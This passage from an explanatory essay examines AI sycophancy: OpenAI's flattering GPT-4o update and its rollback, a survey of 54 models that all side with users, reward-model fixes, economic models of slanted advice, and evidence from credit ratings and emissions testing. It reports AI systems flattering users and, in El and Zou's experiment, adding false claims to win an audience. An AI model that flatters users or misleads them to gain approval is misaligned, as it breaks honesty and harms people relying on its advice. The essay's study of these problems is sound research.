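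OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off.

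Managers had to weigh the testers' doubts against the users' approval. They chose the users, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

In a New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees say that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. If so, the A/B test measured how often people used the product as well as what they said about it, which makes it stronger evidence of demand than the ratings in most experiments.

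The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder says that the team in charge of the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. On either account, managers had a warning from experienced people and released the model because users liked it, though the difference affects how much blame they deserve.

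OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, it had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A version that users liked in testing failed quickly after release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People may enjoy the first few compliments and then tire of them. Publicity could also have mattered, because users can compare responses after a public release, while someone in a small test can't know that the chatbot is calling everyone's ideas brilliant.

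This episode is good evidence that a developer can detect a preference for agreement and build it into a product without pressure from a rival or a plan to flatter anyone. But the quick reversal shows that users' approval in a test doesn't guarantee that a product will survive, at least when the flattery is extreme.

A smaller change might have gone unnoticed. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another copy of the Times article, says that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version that OpenAI restored was not reliably candid either, since GPT-4o was one of the two models behind Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic.

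### When users wanted the old model back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company brought it back. OpenAI later set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, and the protests resumed. Fortune (2026) reported that these users found the newest model, GPT-5.2, comparatively cold.

By then, according to OpenAI, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. Fortune estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 900 million that month, the total would be closer to 900,000. Either group would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's users but could still support a small company. Demand for the old model might have been greater if it had remained the default.

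The protests show that some customers will object strongly to losing an agreeable product, but not that they wanted agreeable advice. They may have missed a warm tone, a familiar voice or a working routine, and losing any of these could make a replacement seem worse even if it were no more candid.

The participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o when they didn't know which they were using. They rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful on a five-point scale and were about five percentage points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again. Both models had the same brief instructions, which differ from those in ChatGPT, so the experiment didn't directly test the two products. But the result suggests that the protesters were unusual, or that their attachment took longer than a three-minute chat to form.

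Public complaints also ran in both directions. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum on ChatGPT, from July to December 2025. Many users found the flattery irritating or worse. One person, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, deliberately gave it weak business ideas and reported that it backed every one. Others compared its answers with other chatbots' or wrote instructions telling it to be more critical. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation and said that it helped them.

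Noshin and colleagues searched for posts with words related to flattery, so their sample can't show how common either attitude is. It does show one reason complaints may not change the default. A user who fixes the problem with an instruction remains a customer, so the company loses nothing by leaving the default unchanged.

### What developers can do about it

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. The company planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier and to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

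These are a company's promises about its own decisions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept them. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it still isn't the same as good advice. Someone told to open a restaurant may be happy with that advice for a year even if it was bad. The underlying difficulty, as *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes it, is that the outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe, so training relies on plentiful signals such as immediate approval.

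Developers can also change the reward model. Sharma and colleagues found an easy way to do this, which was to start each conversation with a short exchange where the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then favoured sycophantic answers less, but this fell far short of solving the problem. In another test, a chatbot told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and a judge chose the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have chosen one only about 25% of the time, when the chatbot had produced nothing better.

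Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the 55% example, it equals the reward gap of 0.20. Subtracting it makes the two answers equally rewarding, so the mix stays at 50:50. The penalty prevents an increase but doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there.

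Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer supports the user only through what it emphasises. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training may teach the model to exploit them. Someone also has to know that the user's belief is false, which is possible for capital cities but not for a company's plans for 2050. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tried their penalty on a real system, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

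Developers could also rely less on human raters. Claude 2's reward model already combined human judgements of helpfulness with an AI's judgements of harmlessness. An AI judge that follows written rules won't necessarily share the raters' preference for agreement, although its own training may have given it the same bias.

Anderson and colleagues would leave the default unchanged and ask developers to offer at least one mode that aims at the user's long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the system should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, and could always overrule its objections. In 2025, OpenAI made a related promise to let users choose among several default personalities. Such choices make a candid adviser easier to get, though the people who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to choose one. They also let anyone who wants agreement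 select it under a respectable label like "supportive", much as Shulman feared.

### Are the models getting worse?

If the pressure to please users outweighed the pressures against it, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend in 54 models from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. They sent each model 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions, with the user leaning opposite ways in the two messages. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, counted the points in each reply that supported or opposed the user's leaning.

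Each model received both versions of each message, so a model that ignored the user's leaning and gave the same arguments both times would average 50% support, however one-sided the decision was. All 54 models gave more support than opposition. They also tended to agree with users and flatter them.

The earliest models in the survey were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the extra-flattering chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The ordinary GPT chatbot in that experiment was already more sycophantic than 35 of the 54 models.

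This is the best available evidence against a race towards ever more flattery, but it has limits. The survey used only the first reply, and sycophancy may increase during a long conversation. The researchers reached the 54 models through the companies' programming interfaces, with the same short instruction to be friendly. ChatGPT was the only consumer app they tested, so they couldn't have detected whether another company had made its own app more flattering through a different system prompt. About a quarter of the replies to each kind of message contained no countable points on either side, and the researchers scored these as neutral. They also gave every model equal weight, although a few of them have most of the users.

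The results also don't show whether companies have settled on the amount of agreement that customers like best or whether similar training data and methods gave their products the same bias. If the bias came from training, a company might be able to remove it without losing any customers.

### What approval is worth to a company

How much a company gains from pleasing users depends partly on how it makes money. If it sells advertising or charges by the message, each extra conversation can bring in revenue. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing rewards continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. With a flat monthly fee, extra messages only add to computing costs, but the company still needs the customer to renew.

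Small changes in renewal rates can be worth a lot of money. If subscribers pay $20 a month and 5% cancel each month, the average customer pays $400 in total (20 / 0.05). If a more agreeable chatbot reduced cancellations to 4%, the average would rise to $500. For a million customers, the difference is $100 million, so a company would need a strong reason to give it up. But nobody has published evidence that flattery reduces cancellations this much over months. The version of GPT-4o that won the A/B test brought people back more often at first, and OpenAI withdrew it within days of release.

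Business customers give AI companies a reason to limit flattery. TechRound, a business news site, warns founders that a chatbot that praises their product ideas is not testing them. A firm that loses money on bad advice can cancel a large contract, and it can afford to test several systems before signing. But the firm may also judge the software by how many employees use it, and then the employees' approval matters again.

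Reputation, lawsuits and regulation may also restrain companies. OpenAI's rollback embarrassed the company, which had to explain itself publicly twice in about a week. A family might sue if a chatbot encouraged a relative's delusions, and a regulator could demand the company's test results. If internal records showed that testers had objected before the launch, the company would find it harder to defend itself in either case.

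All these pressures work best against flattery that is easy to see and causes obvious harm. They work much less well when an adviser mentions six advantages of a plan but only four drawbacks, because the customer is unlikely to notice the omission and could hardly prove that it caused a loss. A company that responded to both its customers' approval and its lawyers' advice might therefore settle on mild, steady agreement, roughly what Conlon and Schwardmann found in all 54 models.

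## Working out when competition rewards accuracy

User ratings and renewals can push a company towards mild, steady agreement with its users, even if it has no rivals. A rival might strengthen that pressure by offering customers a more agreeable adviser, or weaken it by telling them what the first company's adviser left out. Nobody has run an experiment on a whole market for AI advisers, so most of what we know about the effect of rivals comes from economic models.

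### Market selection without intent

Suppose two AI advisers start with 1,000 customers each and gain no new ones. One keeps 92% of its customers each month and the other keeps 90%. After 24 months, the first has about 135 customers left and the second about 80, so the first has 63% of the remaining customers.

If the first adviser keeps more customers because it is more agreeable, the market shifts towards agreeable advice. This can happen without either company changing its product, noticing the difference or wanting the result. The market would shift towards candid advice instead if the candid adviser kept 92%.

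A small gap in retention doesn't necessarily drive anyone out, though. That depends on where new customers come from:

- If both advisers gain the same number of new customers each month, the agreeable one's share settles at about 56%. It settles at the same level if everyone who leaves one adviser moves to the other.
- If new customers follow existing ones, the gap keeps growing. Suppose every 100 customers bring in ten more each month. The candid adviser then stays at 1,000 customers, while the agreeable one grows by 2% a month. After ten years the agreeable adviser has about 10,800 customers and 92% of the market.

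In the second case, the candid adviser has lost most of its market share without losing any customers overall. It can stay in business as long as 1,000 customers cover its costs.

### Balancing accuracy against agreement

Economists often expect competition to improve news as it improves cars, because customers will leave companies that sell bad products. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) accept this argument for readers who want only information, then work out what happens if readers also like to have their beliefs confirmed.

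A newspaper in their model slants a story by leaving out facts, not by inventing them. Suppose official figures show that unemployment has risen from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper warns of a recession and reports the 6.3% rate without mentioning how small the rise was. Another announces a turnaround and says that unemployment inched up by 0.2 points, without mentioning the level.

Readers in the model dislike slant, because it takes effort to work out what really happened. They also dislike news that contradicts them. A reader's benefit from a paper is

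*u* − χ*s*² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *u* is the basic value of the news, *s* is the slant, *n* is the news as the paper reports it, *b* is what the reader already believes, and *P* is the price. The weights χ and φ measure how much the reader dislikes slant and contradiction. If the true data are *d*, the reported news is *n* = *d* + *s*. The slant that gives the reader the greatest benefit is

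*s* = φ(*b* − *d*) / (χ + φ)

Suppose a reader expects the economy to grow by 3%, but the data indicate 1%. If both weights equal one, the best slant is one percentage point, and the reader comes away with an impression of 2%.

| Impression the report gives | Cost of slant | Cost of contradiction | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3% (what the reader expected) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

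The reader likes complete flattery no better than complete candour. A reader who minded slant three times as much would prefer an impression of 1.5%. This resembles the chatbot experiments, where people preferred the default system to a blunter one but gained little or nothing from extra flattery.

The formula also produces slant for readers whose beliefs are right on average. Someone who correctly expects average growth of 2% still dislikes hearing that this year will be much worse, so the newspaper softens the news. With equal weights, it reports only half of the difference between the news and what the reader expected. An adviser that worked this way would turn a severe warning into a mild one, even for a principal who isn't generally optimistic.

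### Rivals who cut the price and keep the slant

Suppose the reader would pay $10 for a report with neither drawback, and each unit of cost in the table lowers that price by $1. Suppose also that the reader's expectation always differs from the data by two points. A newspaper with no rivals can charge $8 for the slanted report but only $6 for the accurate one, so it slants its report.

Now a second newspaper enters, and all readers hold the same belief. The two papers undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing the report, which is zero in the model. Readers save $8, but both papers keep the same slant, and adding more papers makes no difference. If either paper switched to accurate reports, it would have to pay each reader $2 to stay.

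Readers who want only information get accurate news whether there is one newspaper or two. So when all readers share the same belief, competition in this model affects only the price, and readers' preferences determine accuracy. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this to matter most for subjects on which a whole public agrees, such as an unfriendly country. For AI advisers, a similar case might be a shared belief that house prices always recover or that a disaster will not come soon.

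The model leaves out some ways competition could help. All the papers receive the same data, so a rival can't win readers by doing better research. Readers also know how much slant to expect from each paper before they buy it. If AI users notice slant less easily than these readers do, an adviser will lose less by slanting its advice, and the formula then gives more slant.

### Rivals who divide the audience

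Competition can make slant worse when readers disagree. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, with zero as the unbiased position and both weights again equal to one. A single newspaper slants its news towards zero so that both sides will buy it. Two rival newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's belief.

They go that far to avoid a price war. If the papers were nearly identical, most readers would switch to save a few cents. Moving apart loses some readers in the middle but makes the rest less willing to switch, so both papers can charge more. In this example, each charges 3 at the positions they choose, compared with 2 if they had stopped at −1 and 1. A company that owned both papers would not have this reason to exaggerate, so it would still offer different slants to suit different readers, but none more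 extreme than the most extreme readers.

The exact positions depend on the model's assumptions, including that everyone still buys a paper and that discomfort rises with the square of the distance. The prediction also matters less for chatbots, which can adapt to each user. Extending the formulas to that case gives a result between the other two:

| Market | Belief that the source slants towards | Added slant (average square) |
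|---|---|---|
| One newspaper for everyone | The middle of the public | 0 |
| A chatbot that adapts to each user | The user's own | 0.08 |
| Two rival newspapers | Beyond the most extreme readers | 0.56 |

The table doesn't show it, but all three also soften surprises by the same amount. Personalisation therefore makes advice less accurate than a single shared source would, but in this model it does much less damage than two newspapers that polarise the public.

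Personalisation has another disadvantage. Mullainathan and Shleifer describe a "conscientious reader" who reads both a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper. Each paper omits facts that help the other side, so this reader can recover all the facts. In their example, the scandal over President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, papers on each side dug up whatever suited them, and a reader of both could form a fairly complete picture.

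Comparing sources helps only if they leave out different things. Where all readers share a belief, both newspapers omit the same facts and buying the second adds nothing. Two chatbots that each adapt to the same user could have the same problem, even if one came from a left-wing company and the other from a right-wing one. To benefit from comparing them, a user would have to avoid telling them what answer she hoped for.

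### Leaning towards the customer to look competent

Gentzkow and Shapiro reach a more hopeful conclusion about competition. In their model of reputation, sources slant their reports to look competent, but a rival can expose them.

The earlier example of a principal who is 80% sure of a plan can show how much feedback is needed to make honesty the better choice for an adviser. Suppose a good adviser, one that is right 90% of the time, finds evidence that the plan is unsound. Before anyone knows the outcome, a warning would leave the principal 37% confident that the adviser is good, while approval would leave her 57% confident. The adviser's reputation would therefore be 19.8 percentage points higher if it approved the plan than if it gave the warning.

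If the principal always learned whether the plan was sound, the warning would be the better choice. Given its evidence, the adviser puts the chance that the plan is unsound at 69%. Averaging over both outcomes, its expected standing would be 48% after a warning and 32% after approval, a difference of 0.154. If the principal learns the truth with probability *q*, the adviser's expected gain from giving the warning is

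0.154*q* − 0.198(1 − *q*)

This is positive only if *q* is above about 56%. The calculation assumes that the principal takes every answer at face value. A more suspicious principal would give approval less credit, so it would take less feedback to make honesty worthwhile.

Rival advisers can supply some of that feedback. Suppose each rival has an independent 25% chance of showing the principal conclusive evidence about the plan. Two rivals would give her a 44% chance of learning the truth, which is too low for an adviser to benefit from warning her. Three would give her a 58% chance, which is just enough.

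The rivals have to be independent for this to work. Three chatbots built on the same model would probably miss the same evidence, so together they might not expose bad answers much more often than one would alone. Separate ownership also matters, because a company has little reason to let one of its products discredit another.

Customers who mistake agreement for competence reward it, as do those in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, who want agreement for its own sake. A rival's evidence would win over only the first group. The newsletter experiment with Biden and Trump voters found similarly strong preferences for agreement and accuracy, so each model probably describes part of the market.

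### Combining several biased advisers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user could do well with several AI advisers when none shares her goals. They give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's goals are for the patient to recover and for the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

Suppose there are two companies, and each company's system gains three points when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses three when the doctor prescribes the rival's. Averaging the two systems' goals cancels these biases and leaves only the patient's recovery. If the patient needs drug B and the system sponsored by drug A's maker conceals this, the other system gains by telling the doctor, both because the patient recovers and because the doctor prescribes drug B. If the patient needs neither drug,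 each system still has a reason to stop the doctor from prescribing the rival's drug.

The general result requires the user's interests to lie close to some weighted average of the advisers' interests. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the *convex hull*. Formally, there must be weights *w* that are not negative and add up to one, and a constant *c*, such that for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*,

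| Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε

Here *u* is how good the outcome is for the user, *Uᵢ* is how good it is for adviser *i*, and ε is the largest mismatch. An equilibrium is a situation in which no adviser would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose also that one perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best choice. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse with the biased advisers than with the aligned one.

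The proof starts from what would happen if one adviser switched to telling her everything she needs. She would then make her best choice, whichever adviser switched. No adviser gains by switching in equilibrium, so each adviser's utility is at least as high there as it would be if she made her best choice. The same is therefore true of the weighted average of their utilities. That average is within ε of her own utility in both outcomes, so the equilibrium outcome is at most 2ε worse for her.

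Collina and colleagues also cover users who are not perfectly rational, and a user who tests every adviser and then deals only with the one that helps her most, as a hospital or a ministry might when buying software. The guarantee still holds for this second kind of user if her interests lie near the convex hull.

To see whether the condition is realistic, they wrote a prompt to represent a person's ethical judgements and had a language model rephrase it 100 times, creating slightly different AI "personas". Each version then scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average of the personas' scores matched the original's scores much more closely than any single persona's did. The same happened with film ratings and real people's answers to opinion surveys.

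### When every adviser leans the same way

Those rephrased prompts produced errors in different directions around the same target, so the errors could cancel. Errors from sycophancy may not cancel so easily. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 54 models, and every one gave more support than opposition to whatever the user was leaning towards. If three advisers overstate a plan's chance of success by 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, any weighted average of their estimates will overstate it by at least 5 points.

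The theorem concerns what the advisers want, and that survey measured what the models did. But a motive that all the advisers share causes a similar problem. Suppose every adviser gets a bonus worth *k* whenever the user does what she already wanted to do. Every weighted average then contains the same bonus. The constant *c* can absorb half of it, which leaves a mismatch of *k*/2, and the theorem allows the user to lose up to *k*.

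So a bias that the advisers share weakens the guarantee only in proportion to its size. If the bonus is small compared with what the user could lose from a bad decision, competition still protects her from most of the loss. For example, an adviser that gains a little when she buys a house she loves, but loses a lot if the house collapses, has good reason to warn her about weak foundations.

Few companies have that much at stake in their customers' decisions. If a company's income depends on whether she renews her subscription, it may care much more about whether she enjoyed the conversation than about whether her house collapses. The theorem doesn't cover this motive, because each adviser's payoff depends only on what she does and on the facts. A conversation that pleased her without changing her decision wouldn't affect an adviser's payoff in the model, but it could keep her as a real company's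 customer.

The user in the model also cares only about the results of her decision, so the model doesn't cover someone who wants reassurance for its own sake. If we counted that wish among the user's interests, an adviser that served them perfectly would flatter her, and competition between flatterers could meet the theorem's standard while leaving her badly informed.

### What a perfect reasoner could recover

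Collina and colleagues' first result assumes that the user knows how each adviser behaves and draws the right conclusions from its answers. But even a user who reasons perfectly can't recover a warning that her adviser never gave. For example, suppose the same principal, who is 80% sure of her plan, knows that her adviser judges plans correctly 90% of the time but turns half of its warnings into approvals.

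| | Honest adviser | Adviser that hides half of its warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Her confidence after "sound" | 97% | 87% |
| Her confidence after "unsound" | 31% | 31% |
| Share of unsound plans that draw a warning | 90% | 45% |

She corrects for the flattery perfectly by giving approval less weight, so she isn't too optimistic on average. But she now hears a warning about only 45% of unsound plans. When the adviser approves a plan, she knows the adviser may be withholding a warning but can't tell when. A user who believed this adviser was honest would do worse, because she would estimate the risk of failure after an approval at about 3% when it was 13%.

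Consulting more advisers helps if they hide different warnings. Suppose three advisers have the same evidence and each independently hides half of its warnings. She will get at least one warning about 79% of unsound plans. If all three hide the same warnings, that falls to 45%, the same as with one adviser. She should take a single warning seriously even if the other two advisers approve, because these advisers never invent warnings.

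### Training language models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how language models change when they are trained to win over an audience. Two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who each chose between them. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. El and Zou then compared the trained models with their untrained versions on new items, and had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims and other problems.

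These are the results for false or misleading claims after the kind of training that included the audience's thoughts:

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points above 50%) | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
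| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model added the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, a trained model raised the reported number of deaths from at least 78 to 80.

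The paper's percentage increases make some of these changes sound larger than they are. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, which is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The increase in Qwen's social media posts was much larger, at about 31 more misleading posts per thousand. Llama's posts won more often after training and also became more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require misleading it.

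El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience based on demographic details such as age and income instead of short biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign statements rose again. But false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. The results therefore depend partly on how the audience is simulated.

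Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which closely matches the simulated gain. The result doesn't show that people preferred the false claims, because very few of the descriptions contained any and the training could have improved the writing in other ways.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than the paper's title suggests. The two competing messages came from the same model, and no second company took part. A monopolist that tested two versions of an advertisement and kept the more popular one would be training its system in much the same way. El and Zou's results therefore support the claim that training on approval can make a model less truthful, but they give weaker support to the claim that rivals make the problem worse.

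El and Zou's audience could not check claims and never came back after a disappointing purchase. They acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. Advisers also differ from salespeople because their customers pay for the advice itself. A fairer test of competition would let users return to an adviser or leave after seeing some of the results, and would compare a market with one adviser to a market with several.

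### Conditions for competition to help

The models suggest five things to check about any market for advice:

| What to check | Competition tends to make advice more accurate if | Competition tends to preserve or increase bias if |
|---|---|---|
| Why customers like agreement | They take it as a sign of competence | They enjoy it for its own sake |
| How the advisers are biased | Their biases differ | They all lean towards the customer |
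| How customers use them | They compare several | They rely on one |
| What customers learn afterwards | They often find out who was right | They rarely find out |
| How new customers choose | They test the advice | They follow existing customers |

A market doesn't need to meet every condition to reward accuracy. A hospital that tests several systems on past cases could buy an accurate one even if most consumers preferred flattery. But people could still get poor advice in a market with dozens of companies if each person used only one chatbot and all the chatbots tended to side with the user.

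Competition can also help the minority of customers who most want accuracy. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model leaves out this minority because it gives all readers the same taste for agreement. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 customers have the tastes in the growth example and the other 20,000 care only about accuracy. A monopolist that sells a single report earns most by selling a slanted one to everybody for $8, which brings in $800,000. An accurate report priced low enough for everyone to buy would bring in only $600,000, so the 20,000 who want accuracy are offered the slanted report too.

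If a rival can enter the market, it can offer those 20,000 people an accurate report. Each of them loses $1 because the slanted report is less accurate, so each will pay up to $1 more for the accurate one. But if competition among the agreeable advisers has pushed their price down to the cost of serving a customer, the rival can charge at most $1 above that cost. That leaves it at most $20,000 per report to spend on research and testing. If it needs $50,000, it will fail.

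Competition therefore gives candid advisers a chance to enter the market but limits how much they can spend on being accurate. They are more likely to succeed with customers for whom mistakes are expensive. A bank that could lose millions on a bad loan would pay the missing $30,000 itself.

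## Checking the theory against markets for ratings, inspections and financial advice

Companies that borrow money pay for their credit ratings, and drivers pay for their emissions tests. Both can switch to another provider if they dislike the result. These markets are much older than AI advice, and economists have measured how the accuracy of ratings and tests changed with the number of competing providers.

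### A third agency enters the bond market

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. The borrower pays for the rating, and investors and regulators use it for free. The borrower wants a high grade because it makes borrowing cheaper, while investors generally want an accurate one.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating for decades. Then Fitch, a much smaller agency, began to expand. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. The growth varied by industry. In real estate, Fitch's average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s, but in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12% to 15%.

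In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this unevenness to find that the two older agencies, S&P and Moody's, gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its financial accounts.

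Higher grades would do little harm if everyone knew how to discount them, so Becker and Milbourn also tested how informative the ratings were. The link between a bond's rating and the interest rate that investors demanded was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high. Ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default within three years. The most striking figures compare companies with "junk" ratings and companies with the safer "investment-grade" ratings. The default rates in this table are worked out from the paper's coefficients:

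| Fitch's share of ratings | Junk-rated companies that default | Investment-grade companies that default | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 7.7 |
| 31% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.2 |

Most of the sharp fall in the ratio comes from junk-rated companies defaulting less often. If the agencies had only become more generous, both default rates should have risen, because the safest junk-rated companies would have moved up and become the riskiest investment-grade ones. Defaults may just have been rarer in the years when Fitch was large, and this comparison doesn't adjust for the year.

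Other versions of the test do allow for it. With controls for the year, the industry and each company's accounts, ratings still had almost two-thirds less predictive power when Fitch's market share was high than when it was low. When Becker and Milbourn let the predictive power of ratings vary by year and industry, the estimated effect was about half as large and only weakly significant. The sample contained 186 defaults, too few to settle the size of the effect.

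Fitch's growth was also not an experiment, so something else might have caused both the growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in industries where borrowing or profits were rising, or where defaults were harder to predict from company accounts. Ratings rose more for companies with heavy debts, which had the most to gain from a good rating. But whether competition caused the higher ratings remains an open question. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the Fitch result with further controls for outside influences on Fitch's market share, and weighed it against the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

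Becker and Milbourn think that competition from Fitch lowered the quality of ratings by reducing the value of a good reputation. If quality did fall, it probably wasn't because companies shopped around. S&P and Moody's rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays, so a company can't suppress a bad grade from either by refusing to hire it.

Suppose that inflating its ratings would earn an agency an extra $10 million now but carry a 5% chance of ruining it. If its future profits are worth $400 million, the expected loss is $20 million, so honesty is more profitable. If a rival cuts those future profits to $150 million, the expected loss falls to $7.5 million, and inflating the ratings becomes more profitable. This can happen even if customers aren't vain. The same incentive could affect an AI company that expects thin profits or doubts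 it will survive.

### Garages that pass cars that should fail

In New York State, private garages test cars for emissions. The driver pays a fee set by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The state relies on the result to keep dirty cars off the road, and if one passes, the public breathes its exhaust.

A garage has a reason to be lenient because a test can bring in more valuable work. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Their example is a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, which needs more than $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year, about half of it gross profit. About 42% of owners returned the next year. If everyone who returned also had all their servicing and repairs done there, failing a car like this would cost the garage around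 $50 in expected profit the following year, more than the test fee.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They measured competition by counting the other test centres within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They couldn't observe whether a particular pass was fraudulent, so they compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

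| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All cars | +0.09 |
| Model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Model years 2001 and later | 0.00 |
| Ordinary makes | +0.11 |
| Luxury makes | −0.06 (not significant) |

Competition raised pass rates only for cars built before 2001, which is the best evidence that the extra passes were fraudulent. The tests read fault codes stored in the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes by disconnecting the battery, but the computer then reports some of its checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for the older cars and only one for newer cars, so the older cars were easier to pass dishonestly.

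Luxury car owners were less likely than others to change garages when alternatives were nearby, and garages didn't become more lenient towards them as the number of rivals grew. This suggests that customers' willingness to switch plays a role in whether competition makes garages more lenient.

Another comparison is less convincing. Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that test only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities. These garages don't compete for customers, so if nearby test centres raised pass rates only through competition, they should have had no effect on fleet garages. Instead, fleet garages' pass rates were about 0.8 points lower for each extra test centre nearby. Fleet vehicles may wear out faster in dense cities, but even if that isn't the reason, these garages are an imperfect control group.

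The overall effect of competition was small. About 93% of cars passed, so an extra rival led garages to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. If every garage had gained one rival, garages would have issued about 25,000 more passes in four years. The first rival had a larger effect, perhaps three times the average. But earlier studies of emissions testing in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed. An extra competitor on the same block therefore accounts for little of the cheating, although the threat of losing customers to garages further away could account for more.

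Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found other signs of manipulation. The number of test results dropped abruptly at the legal limit. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

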